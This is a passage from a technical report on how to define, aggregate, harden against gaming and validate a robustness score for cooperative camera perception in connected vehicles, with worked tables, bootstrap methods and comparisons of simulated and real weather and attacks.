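A plain mean gives each of the four faults a weight of 0.25. An exposure-weighted mean weights each fault by its share of the time with bad images. Suppose a fleet works in a desert, where brightness accounts for 70% of that time and the other three faults for 10% each. Brightness then gets a weight of 0.7, and the other faults get 0.1 each.

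| Way of combining | Retention | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exposure-weighted mean | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Minimum | 0.64 | −0.10 |
| Mean of the worst half, equal weights | 0.65 | −0.08 |

The same detector's robustness factor ranges from −0.10 to 0.72, depending on the row and column. All these figures are correct, but they describe different things. The plain mean of retention shows that the team keeps about two thirds of its accuracy. The plain mean of the gain kept shows that cooperation is almost worthless under these faults, and its minimum shows that cooperation does harm under at least one of them.

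The exposure-weighted mean predicts average performance if someone has measured the exposure, but it can hide a serious failure in a condition with a weight of 0.1. The desert fleet's gain kept is a respectable 0.15 even though cooperation is harmful in fog and motion blur.

Such a failure always shows up in the minimum, but the minimum depends on a single result, so improvements elsewhere don't change it. It also penalises thorough testing, because adding a condition to the catalogue can lower the minimum but never raise it. The tail mean is a compromise that averages several bad conditions, but someone has to choose $\alpha$. In the desert example, the worst fifth of exposure consists of fog and motion blur, with a gain kept of −0.08, while the worst half includes enough brightness to raise it to 0.07.

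These choices can also reverse a ranking. The next table compares two repairs, pooled statistics and AgentNorm, on DiscoNet, another detector in the same tests. It combines DiscoNet's scores under the same four faults.

| Way of combining AP@0.5 | Pooled statistics | AgentNorm | Better repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 45.1 | 46.9 | AgentNorm |
| Plain mean without occlusion | 47.7 | 51.3 | AgentNorm |
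| Exposure-weighted mean | 51.9 | 51.2 | Pooled statistics |
| Minimum | 37.5 | 33.6 | Pooled statistics |
| Mean of the worst half | 40.2 | 41.0 | AgentNorm |

Wang and colleagues leave occlusion out of their averages, which raises AgentNorm's lead from 1.8 to 3.7 points. They report the occlusion results separately, so readers can check the effect, which they could not do from a single robustness factor.

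### What a definition has to fix

Defining a robustness factor requires seven choices. The table shows how changing one choice at a time affects the plain mean retention of 0.69, using published scores for the same detector.

| To be fixed | Choice behind the 0.69 | Result of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | AP@0.5 | 0.73 with AP@0.7 |
| Set of conditions | Four faults at severity 5 | 0.80 at severity 3 |
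| Weights | Equal | 0.72 with the desert weights |
| Agents affected | Collaborators only | 0.01 to 0.20 for single faults that also affect the ego agent |
| Reference point | Zero detections | 0.04 if zero means the ego agent alone |
| Way of combining | Mean | 0.64 with the minimum |
| Uncertainty | None stated | An interval of unknown width |

Which agents are affected matters far more than the weights. Suppose the fog reaches every camera in one foggy scene out of five. If AP is 0.66 in those scenes and 37.25 in the other foggy scenes, the weighted average is 29.9 AP, which lowers retention from 0.66 to 0.53. A factor based only on faults in collaborators would miss this loss and most of the joint failures that make extra cameras less useful.

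Any cap on individual results also needs to be stated. The Princeton measure caps ratios at 1, so a lucky gain under one disturbance can't cancel a loss under another. Raising negative values of the gain kept to zero would be a mistake. In the AttFuse example, it would erase the two negative values, which are the evidence of harm, and double the mean from 0.04 to 0.08.

Averaging different measures is also a problem. In the example, retention and gain kept average 0.36, but this number has no meaning because zero retention means the team detects nothing, while zero gain kept means it does no better than the ego-only baseline. If that baseline is fixed, gain kept is retention rescaled, so averaging the two counts the same information twice.

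### Why attacks should not be averaged with weather

An exposure-weighted mean needs a frequency for each condition. Fog has one, at least for a given place and season, and it doesn't depend on how well the cars handle fog. The frequency of attacks isn't fixed, because attackers choose when to attack. Attacks may be rare while they fail and become common once someone publishes a method that works, so a frequency measured before then can be wrong afterward.

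Suppose a team has a retention of 0.70 in bad weather and 0.20 under attack, and let $q$ be the share of bad conditions that are attacks. The combined score is

$$F = (1-q) \times 0.70 + q \times 0.20$$

$F$ is 0.695 when $q$ is 0.01 and 0.45 when $q$ is 0.5. Nobody can measure $q$ in advance, so an evaluator can get any $F$ between 0.20 and 0.70 by choosing $q$. A small $q$ also gives developers a poor incentive. When $q$ is 0.01, raising retention in bad weather from 0.70 to 0.71 would increase $F$ about five times as much as a fall in retention under attack from 0.20 to zero would reduce it.

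An operator dividing a budget between better lenses and better security still has to estimate how often attacks will happen. Making that estimate openly, for several values of $q$, is better than building one value into the factor.

Existing agent benchmarks already separate adversarial robustness from other kinds. Rabanser and colleagues don't test attacks, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists adversarial robustness separately from robustness to faults, environments and prompts. But an attacker can wait until fog has degraded the cameras' view, so attack tests should include some with cameras that are already degraded.

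### A candidate definition

The definition below is a proposal, not an existing standard, and its minimums are invented. It treats the robustness factor as a profile of four components, and a team passes only if it reaches the minimum on every one. An untested component counts as a failure. The last two columns show the profile for AttFuse with and without AgentNorm, calculated with the desert weights and relative to each version's own clean score.

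| Component | Calculation | Minimum | AttFuse | AttFuse with AgentNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Exposure-weighted mean over natural faults | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Share of gain kept | Lowest value over the same faults | 0 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Attacked performance | Lowest score found under a named threat model, divided by the clean score | 0.67 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Task success | Closed-loop success rate under the same faults, divided by the clean rate | 0.90 | Not tested | Not tested |

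The profile should also include the clean score, the clean cooperation gain, the joint failure count and which agents had each fault. At least one of the attacks should be designed to defeat the team's defence.

Two of the minimums have a rationale. The minimum of zero for gain kept is the break-even point. The minimum of 0.67 for attacked performance is the ego-only score divided by the clean team's score, which AttFuse could keep against any false message by ignoring all messages. When only collaborators have faults, a team whose gain never falls below zero already retains at least 0.67 of its clean score, so the minimum for retention has to be higher than that to add a further requirement. The minimum for task success would depend on the vehicle and its speed. Rabanser and colleagues also propose minimum thresholds before an agent moves from a pilot to real use, with stricter requirements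 for agents that act without human approval.

The profile may seem to understate AgentNorm's benefit, because the repaired team still fails the no-harm test, by a slightly larger margin than before, despite large gains under the other three faults. A tail mean would reflect more of the improvement, since the average gain kept over the worst half of faults rises from −0.08 to 0.23.

But the failed component shows that a blocked lens still makes cooperation harmful. With the mean alone, an operator would have approved the system and discovered this problem only once it was on the road. Wang and colleagues suggest combining AgentNorm with a mechanism that detects missing image content and gives the affected collaborator less weight. The operator could add that mechanism and repeat the test.

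Comparing two teams that both pass is harder. If one is at least as good on every component and better on at least one, it is the better choice for any set of positive weights. If each is better on some components, the choice depends on which components matter more to the buyer. Li and colleagues recommend plotting such systems as a trade-off frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both task success and safety. A single number is still useful for narrower jobs, such as comparing successive versions of one detector on the same test, where the weights stay fixed and engineers can look up the separate results.

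### Raising the score without improving the team

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Developers can inflate a robustness factor for cameras in at least four such ways, sometimes by accident.

The easiest way to inflate a relative robustness score is to start from a low clean score. In *RoboBEV*, the detector with the highest resilience rate, 76.87%, is a small version of BEVFormer that uses no earlier frames and has a clean score of only 0.2622. One version of SOLOFusion keeps just 64.53% of its clean score but starts from 0.5381, so it averages about 0.35 on damaged images, against 0.20 for the small BEVFormer. The safeguard is to set an absolute minimum for accuracy on damaged images alongside the relative one, because a developer can't meet the absolute minimum by making the clean detector worse.

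Choosing mild severities raises the result just as effectively. At severity 3, AttFuse's scores under the four faults are 38.85, 42.53, 53.00 and 46.99. Compared with severity 5, the mean gain kept rises from 0.04 to 0.38 and the worst value from −0.10 to 0.03, so the unrepaired detector passes the no-harm test it fails at severity 5. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the severities before the test. Results should cover the whole range, including the level at which cooperation starts to do harm, so readers can judge the remaining margin.

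A team can also look robust because it barely cooperates. In the RCP-Bench results, the detector without fusion loses nothing under timing misalignment because it receives no messages. V2X-ViT loses 18% of its AP@0.5 under that fault but still scores 47.9, compared with 35.7 for the detector without fusion. The definition of the robustness factor can exclude teams that barely cooperate by requiring a minimum cooperation gain, in AP points, on clean images.

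The last trick is to tune a system to the listed faults. AttFuse with AgentNorm keeps an average of 72% of its gain under fog, motion blur and brightness, but does worse than the ego agent alone under occlusion. An engineer who developed a repair using only the first three faults could be similarly surprised by occlusion. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some faults secret until the final test and replacing them after each round. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend that tests of software agents generate new conditions from adjustable settings instead of reusing a fixed set.

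If the faults are secret, outside researchers can't reproduce a result until the evaluators release the images. Publishing each set of images once its round is over would solve most of this problem.

### Confidence intervals from scenes

Every component of the profile needs a confidence interval, since a different sample of traffic would have given a different score. Gain kept is especially sensitive to such errors. In the AttFuse example, a two-point error in the score under a fault changes retention by 0.04 but gain kept by 0.11, because retention divides the error by 56.81 and gain kept divides it by 18.50. In fog, the team scored only 1.06 points below the ego agent alone, so without an interval it is unclear whether cooperation did harm.

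Wang and colleagues evaluated each of these methods once, because the calculation always gives the same result on the same frames. This repeatability doesn't show how much the score would change with other streets and traffic.

The usual way to estimate a confidence interval for the score is a bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times with replacement and recomputes the score each time. Resampling individual frames would make the interval far too narrow, because a team that misses a car in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

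For a simple average, the effective number of independent frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $k$ the number per scene and $\rho$ the correlation between frames of the same scene. The OPV2V test set has 2,170 frames. Scenes in the whole dataset average 157 frames, which would make about 14 scenes in the test set. If $\rho$ were 0.2, an invented but modest value, those frames would carry as much information as 67 independent ones. An interval calculated from frames would then be less than a fifth as wide as it should be. AP isn't a simple average, but it has the same problem.

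The bootstrap should therefore resample whole scenes:

1. Draw as many scenes as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and keep all frames of each scene drawn.
2. On those frames, recompute the clean score, the ego-only score and the score under every fault.
3. Recompute the component from these scores, including the choice of the worst fault if the component is a minimum.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

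Using the same scenes for all the scores matters because a difficult junction then lowers both the clean score and the foggy score, and part of that variation cancels out when the evaluator divides one by the other. In closed-loop tests, the unit to resample is the route. If a dataset has several scenes from the same junction, resampling junctions is safer.

With only about 14 scenes, even this interval is rough, and adding more frames from the same scenes would hardly help. The team should pass a component only if the lower end of the interval reaches the minimum, which gives developers a reason to test in more places.

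The interval also applies only to the particular trained network. Wang and colleagues tested a second attention-fusion model, trained independently of AttFuse. With severe fog on the collaborators' cameras and no repair, it scored 29.42 AP@0.5, almost eight points below AttFuse. To claim that a design is robust, and not just one trained copy of it, a developer has to train it several times and include the variation between those networks in the interval.

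## Whether the factor predicts real sensor failures and attacks

Most robustness scores for cooperative cameras come from using software to degrade images or alter messages, so a robustness factor built from them describes how a team behaves under those simulated conditions. A city or a regulator needs to know what happens when a lens ices over or someone tapes a printed pattern to a van. A confidence interval from resampled scenes shows how much a score would change with different traffic, but not whether simulated fog does the same damage as real fog.

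### Rare faults on demand and faults nobody planned

Simulation is most clearly useful for rare events. Researchers might record a junction for years before two of its three cameras go dark while a pedestrian is crossing. A simulator can stage that scene a thousand times, with a matching clean run each time. It can also cover every combination of conditions. Queen's University used CARLA to generate 110 scenarios, one for each combination of five road layouts, 11 kinds of weather and daylight, and two traffic densities, with five viewpoints per scenario.

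Supporters of field data reply that a simulator contains only the faults its builders thought of. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is software that degrades test images in realistic ways, yet its *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* calls testing on diverse real-world data the gold standard, though it adds that collecting such data exhaustively is prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible.

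Real faults also occur together. *CoInfra* (Ning, Yang et al., 2025) shows a roadside unit in freezing rain, where ice blurred the images from both cameras and blocked some of its LiDAR beams. A benchmark that applies one fault to one sensor at a time would miss this combination and could overstate how much LiDAR helps when cameras fail.

### Image filters and models of the camera

"Fog" can mean at least three things in image tests, according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026). In corruption benchmarks, it is an algorithm designed to stress a model. In image-quality research, it is a distortion that makes a picture look worse to people. In physical models, it depends on the distance to each object, the shape of the scene and the light. The usual physical formula for a pixel is

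$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

where $J$ is the pixel's value in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the fog's density. When visibility is 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.039 per metre. Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres from the roadside camera and 80 metres from the car. The roadside image keeps 46% of her contrast and the car's image keeps 4%. A filter that lays the same haze over every pixel would fade her equally in both images, and would therefore understate the value of the roadside camera.

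Simulated darkness has a similar problem. *RESBev* darkens an image by multiplying its pixel values by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3, so two of its three severities are nearly identical. Multiplication shrinks the noise along with the signal. A real camera at night collects fewer photons, and its noise shrinks more slowly than its signal. If a pixel collects $N$ electrons and the electronics add noise of $\sigma$ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

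$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + \sigma^2}}$$

With 10,000 electrons in daylight and $\sigma = 5$, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 100. With 1% of that light, it falls to about 9. A software filter that darkens the daylight picture by the same amount leaves the ratio at about 100, apart from rounding error.

NRTK models the physical process. It can simulate changes to the scene before light reaches the camera, to the sensor, or to later processing such as compression. Users vary quantities such as aperture, focal length, pixel size and the share of photons that the sensor converts into a signal. An engineer can measure these on the actual camera, unlike a filter's severity level. NRTK treats its results as signs of possible sensitivity, not as a replacement for operational validation, and recommends using them to decide which real conditions to record first.

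Simulated hardware faults can also be too simple. *RESBev* replaces a crashed camera's image with solid black, and a lost frame with a picture from another of the car's cameras. A real camera might instead freeze on its last picture, which could do more harm than a black image because the encoder would process it as normal input.

### Severity settings and actual difficulty

A robustness factor usually relies on the assumption that a higher severity level makes the task harder. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested this assumption in *VLM-RobustBench* on nine vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They applied 42 faults at low, middle and high severity to multiple-choice questions about images from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning.

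A case counted as a violation if a model lost more accuracy at one severity than at the next one up. Violations occurred in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect on difficulty, 83% of cases would be violations, because five of the six possible orders of three results contain one. The severity labels therefore carried some information, but not enough to rely on. The average rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

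Some violations are probably noise. Another sample of questions could give a different order. Saxena and colleagues argue that sampling variance can't explain the violations because the random seeds were fixed, but a fixed seed only makes the same test repeatable. They used 869 MMBench questions, so one answer changes the score by about 0.12 points. In 304 of the 378 low-severity results, the model lost at most one point, and a few answers could reverse the order of such small losses. The published definitions also differ on whether a tie counts as a violation.

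Other reversals are too large and consistent to dismiss. Low-severity glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered the models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while strong darkening lowered them by 1.6. In the Qwen3-VL family, glass blur lowered scores by 6.96 points at low severity but only 4.10 at high severity.

Object detectors seem to behave more predictably. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four detectors steadily lost accuracy on everyday photographs as most types of corruption became more severe. SenseWeather, however, found only a weak link between weather intensity and detection accuracy. A team of vision-language agents therefore needs testing at every severity, and even for detectors the highest severity may not be the worst case.

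### Simulated and real weather on the same models

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested the same networks on simulated and real bad conditions. The networks label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and all were trained on Cityscapes photographs, which show ordinary weather. The simulated test applied 15 types of corruption at severity 3 to other Cityscapes photographs. The real test used ACDC, a set of photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

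The table gives the correlation across networks between simulated and real scores. The intervals are rough calculations that count each of the 26 listed Cityscapes networks once. They are probably too narrow because many of the networks share a design.

| Simulated fault | Real condition | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
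| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Simulated snow predicted which networks would do well in real snow. Simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and simulated frost predicted it better. The low figure for night is unsurprising, because this catalogue's brightness fault makes pictures lighter. A shared name is therefore weak evidence that a simulated fault resembles a real condition. But substituting frost for fog after seeing the results would also be risky, since one of 15 faults may match well by luck.

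Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the 0.759 that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions in the wild. That goes too far, because they correlated accuracy scores and not losses. Their networks range from UNet, published in 2015, to recent designs, and a better network tends to score higher in every condition. The two sets of scores could therefore agree even if simulated losses predicted nothing about real ones. A partial correlation removes the effect of clean accuracy:

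$$r_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{rc}^2)}}$$

Here $s$, $r$ and $c$ stand for the simulated, real and clean scores. If the simulated and real scores each had a correlation of 0.85 (an invented figure) with the clean score, the 0.759 would shrink to 0.13. With correlations of 0.7, also invented, it would shrink to 0.53. Without the clean correlations, the study supports using simulated faults to pick an accurate network, but is much weaker evidence that simulated retention predicts real retention.

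A correlation also doesn't show whether the simulated losses are the right size. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) compares segmentation networks' scores under simulated rain with their scores on ACDC's images of real rain. With the paper's own simulator, CascadeRS, SegFormer's scores largely overlapped with its scores in real rain. FastSeg and GCNet lost more accuracy in the simulated rain than in real rain, particularly when the simulated rain was heavier. A simulator that matches real rain for one network can therefore be too harsh for another. An older simulator, PBR, reduced accuracy far more than real rain did because it drew extreme, unrealistic streaks.

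Training experiments provide indirect evidence. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), training on simulated fog alone did not fully close the gap to real fog. Training on simulated fog before real fog improved the detection score by up to 0.0117 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For cooperative detectors, the closest comparison is the LiDAR test by Ma and colleagues, in which deleting background points did far more damage on real recordings than in simulation. The effect also varied widely among real recordings. Another detector, F-Cooper, lost 3%, 24% and 7% of its correct detections on three public recordings after the same kind of deletion. Data from one junction would therefore be too little to validate a factor, and a mismatch there would be weak evidence against it.

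### Real cooperative recordings in bad weather

CoInfra is one of the largest real datasets of this kind. Ning and colleagues mounted sensor units on light poles at the University of Waterloo and released recordings from eight of them around a roundabout. The recordings include 589,000 camera images taken in sun, rain, heavy snow and freezing rain. On average, 2.68 units observed each object, so the data can be used to count how often several agents miss the same object.

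For *V2XScenes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 26 roadside sensors and nine onboard sensors to record cooperation between vehicles and roadside equipment in difficult conditions. They labelled the sequences by scene, including weather and traffic. *CATS-V2V* covers cooperation between vehicles, with 100 clips and 1.26 million camera images from ten locations in ten weather conditions. It is unclear whether the V2X-Radar dataset includes fog. *V2X-Radar* (2024) lists rain, fog and snow, but Ning and colleagues list only clear, rainy and snowy weather.

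These datasets organise their recordings by weather and traffic but don't record camera faults. The label "snow" doesn't show whether a given lens was clear, wet or covered at a given moment. Without that information, nobody can check whether a simulated blocked lens causes the same loss of performance as a real one.

Real weather recordings also lack an exact clean counterpart, and ground-truth labels are less certain in bad weather. Annotators drew CoInfra's boxes on the merged LiDAR scans from all units, and snow adds noise to those scans and leaves fewer returns. Combining eight viewpoints and filling gaps between frames reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it.

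CoInfra also has a smaller set of recordings with a self-driving shuttle, but only in clear weather. Ning and colleagues measured how completely the vehicle was aware of relevant road users in dangerous situations, and report that roadside sensing raised this from 33–46% to 86–100%. The shuttle recordings can't show how much of that gain would remain in snow.

CoInfra reports real measurements of one kind of fault, late messages. During busy hours, 0.162% of messages took more than 100 milliseconds to arrive in clear weather, and 0.421% in snow. If delays at different units were independent, at least one of eight messages would be that late in 3.3% of fusion steps in snow, or about once every three seconds at ten steps a second. A simulation that delays one collaborator at a time could leave out cases where several messages are late together.

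The measurements also show that a real network can perform much worse than ideal calculations predict. An early-fusion message was calculated to take 163 milliseconds, but when several CoInfra units sent pairs of compressed images of about the same total size over a commercial 5G network, the average delay was 2.2 seconds and 64% of the messages never arrived.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

An official test already includes physical variation, although only for single vehicles. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, publishes safety ratings for new cars. Its 2026 crash-avoidance protocol starts with a standard range of tightly controlled scenarios. The manufacturer predicts the car's result for each combination of speed and impact position, and testers then verify a random selection. The protocol adds "robustness layers", which repeat the scenarios under more varied conditions:

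- Perception layers change what the sensors have to detect. They include other types and colours of vehicle, rain, fog, dirt, ice, darkness down to 1 lux, glare and roadside clutter.
- Control layers change the situation slightly, for example by letting a person drive instead of a robot, or by altering the other vehicle's speed, acceleration, position or heading.

Manufacturers often demonstrate the perception layers with data from public roads, while control layers generally need tests on a track.

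Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how the layers that can be reproduced on a test track affect one production camera and one long-range radar. They mounted both on a saloon car and compared the detections with satellite positions accurate to two centimetres. At night, the camera detected the target much less often and estimated its distance and speed less accurately, while the radar was hardly affected.

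Changing the other car's heading also reduced the camera's detections at 100 to 150 metres and increased its distance errors at shorter distances. Heading is a control layer, which isn't supposed to test perception. Perez and colleagues expect that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software instead of buying better sensors. That may be true of the small effects, but control software can't react to a car the camera misses unless another sensor detects it.

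The study didn't test rain, fog or dirt, and its results apply to two sensors on one car. A version for cooperative teams would need a roadside unit at the track and would have to specify which agents have each fault. Recording a prediction and then checking a random sample would work well for a robustness factor.

### Printed and projected attacks

Software tests of attacks also leave out some real-world conditions. *A Multi-Agent Security Testbed for the Analysis of Attacks and Defenses* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that replays simulated recordings from one car and several roadside units. Researchers can corrupt any of these agents and let the attackers act separately or together. But the tests are open-loop, so a car can't brake when it detects a false obstacle. Hallyburton and colleagues also ran the detector in advance and replayed its output, so the system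 can't test a new pattern placed in the scene. They add that many other studies assume a fixed number of agents, no delay and no lost messages.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 237 papers and classified only 19 as specifically about attacks on autonomous systems. They cite stickers on traffic signs and printed patches as evidence that attacks can work in the physical world. They also argue that digital tests of perception alone rarely expose weaknesses that arise when perception output feeds into planning and control.

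Because a printed pattern $\delta$ stays the same in every view $v$, it can do no more damage than a digital attack that chooses a new alteration $\delta_v$ of the same area for each view. If $S_v$ is the team's score in view $v$ and there are $V$ views, then

$$\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} S_v(\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\min_{\delta_v} S_v(\delta_v)$$

Distance also limits the printed pattern. On a camera like CoInfra's, with 1,920 pixels across a 79-degree view, a pattern half a metre wide covers about 58 pixels at 10 metres and 15 at 40 metres, so details that the attack needs may be lost at the longer distance.

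However, the inequality holds only if both attackers are allowed to make the same changes. Most digital threat models exclude things a person at the roadside can do, such as printing a larger sheet, projecting a pattern that changes as cars approach, or shining a lamp into the lens. Robustness on the road may therefore be lower than the score from a digital attack.

### A validation protocol

No standard procedure exists for checking a robustness factor against real failures. The procedure below would work for either a single number or the candidate four-component profile.

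1. Fix the factor before collecting any field data. Publish its faults, severities, weights and evaluation code, freeze the trained networks, and record the loss that the factor predicts for each one.
2. Log real faults on every agent, with exact times, in all seasons and at many sites.
3. Pair each fault with a clean run that shows the same traffic, as closely as the fault allows.
4. Compare the predicted losses with the observed ones, and the predicted ranking of the networks with the observed ranking.
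5. Test printed and projected attacks on a closed track, then repeat the tests with attackers who know the defence.

Developers should calibrate the severities in step 1 on separate images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, compares simulated rain and snow with photographs of real weather, using two appearance statistics for each. At every severity, these statistics must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This excludes clearly unrealistic settings, but images with matching statistics can still cause different losses, as the mismatch between pixel histograms and detector accuracy showed.

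The table gives one way to carry out steps 2 and 3.

| Fault | What to log | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Soiling or ice | Regular photographs of each lens | A second camera beside it with a clean lens |
| Glare | Position of the sun, share of saturated pixels | A shaded camera beside it |
| Blackout | Power supply and frame counter | A backup camera with its own power |
| Lost synchronisation | Capture and arrival times on a shared clock | The same frames, realigned afterwards |

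The log has to come from instruments and inspections, not from the detector's mistakes. If engineers checked for dirt only after the detector missed a pedestrian, they would overlook dirty lenses that caused no failures, and dirt would appear more harmful than it is. Recording all agents' faults on one clock also shows how often several agents fail together. Correct positions should come from a source the fault can't affect, such as the satellite reference Perez and colleagues used.

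Step 4 needs two comparisons because a factor can rank networks correctly but still mispredict how much accuracy they lose. Suppose it predicts that four networks will keep 80, 72, 65 and 60% of their accuracy, and in the field they keep 50, 44, 38 and 31%. The ranking is correct, so a buyer who relied on the factor would still choose the best network. But a regulator who required 60% would have approved all four, even though none reaches that level in the field. The average difference between prediction and observation, 28.5 percentage points here, measures this error.

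In step 5, testers should print the pattern that worked in software and film it at several distances, angles and light levels. They should also film a harmless print of the same size as a control, since any large object on a van could confuse a detector. Dividing the physical success rate by the digital one then shows how much of the attack's effect remains after printing. Testers should run attacks on messages over the real radio link, with its usual deadlines and losses.

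### Results that would refute the factor

Developers should state in advance which results would count against their factor. Four would be serious enough to reject it, at least for the use they concern:

- The factor predicts field losses no better than the clean score alone does. The extra testing would then add nothing.
- Observed retention is clearly below the prediction, by more than a margin fixed in advance, such as ten percentage points. The factor might still rank networks, but nobody should use it as a safety minimum.
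- Teams that pass the no-harm requirement in simulation do worse in the field than their ego agents would alone.
- An attack within the stated threat model pushes the score below the claimed minimum. One such attack is enough, however many others failed.

A correlation that doesn't differ clearly from zero is harder to interpret, because a study of only a few networks may be too small to detect a real relationship.

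### How many models and scenes

The table gives the rank correlation that a study needs to differ from zero at the 5% level, in a two-sided test.

| Networks compared | Rank correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

With ten networks, as many as RCP-Bench compares, the correlation would therefore need to be about 0.65. Even that would be modest evidence. Its 95% interval would run from roughly zero to 0.9, and if the scores followed a normal distribution, the factor would still rank about one in four pairs of networks in the wrong order. Ten versions of the same design would also provide weaker evidence than ten different designs.

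Counting failures requires far more data. If a team fails in a share $p$ of scenes, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent scenes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 scenes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%. Even with no failures, the bound would be 3% for the 100 clips of CATS-V2V and 19% for a test set of 14 scenes.

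Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high. A car that passes 200 junctions a day could fail once every five days and still be within the bound. The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, so testing 3,000 scenes in clear weather would provide almost no evidence about failures in icy conditions.

The bound doesn't cover attacks, because it assumes that future scenes will resemble a random draw from the same conditions as the test. A team that fails in one scene out of 10,000 will probably get through a 3,000-scene test without failing, but an attacker could recreate that scene every day.
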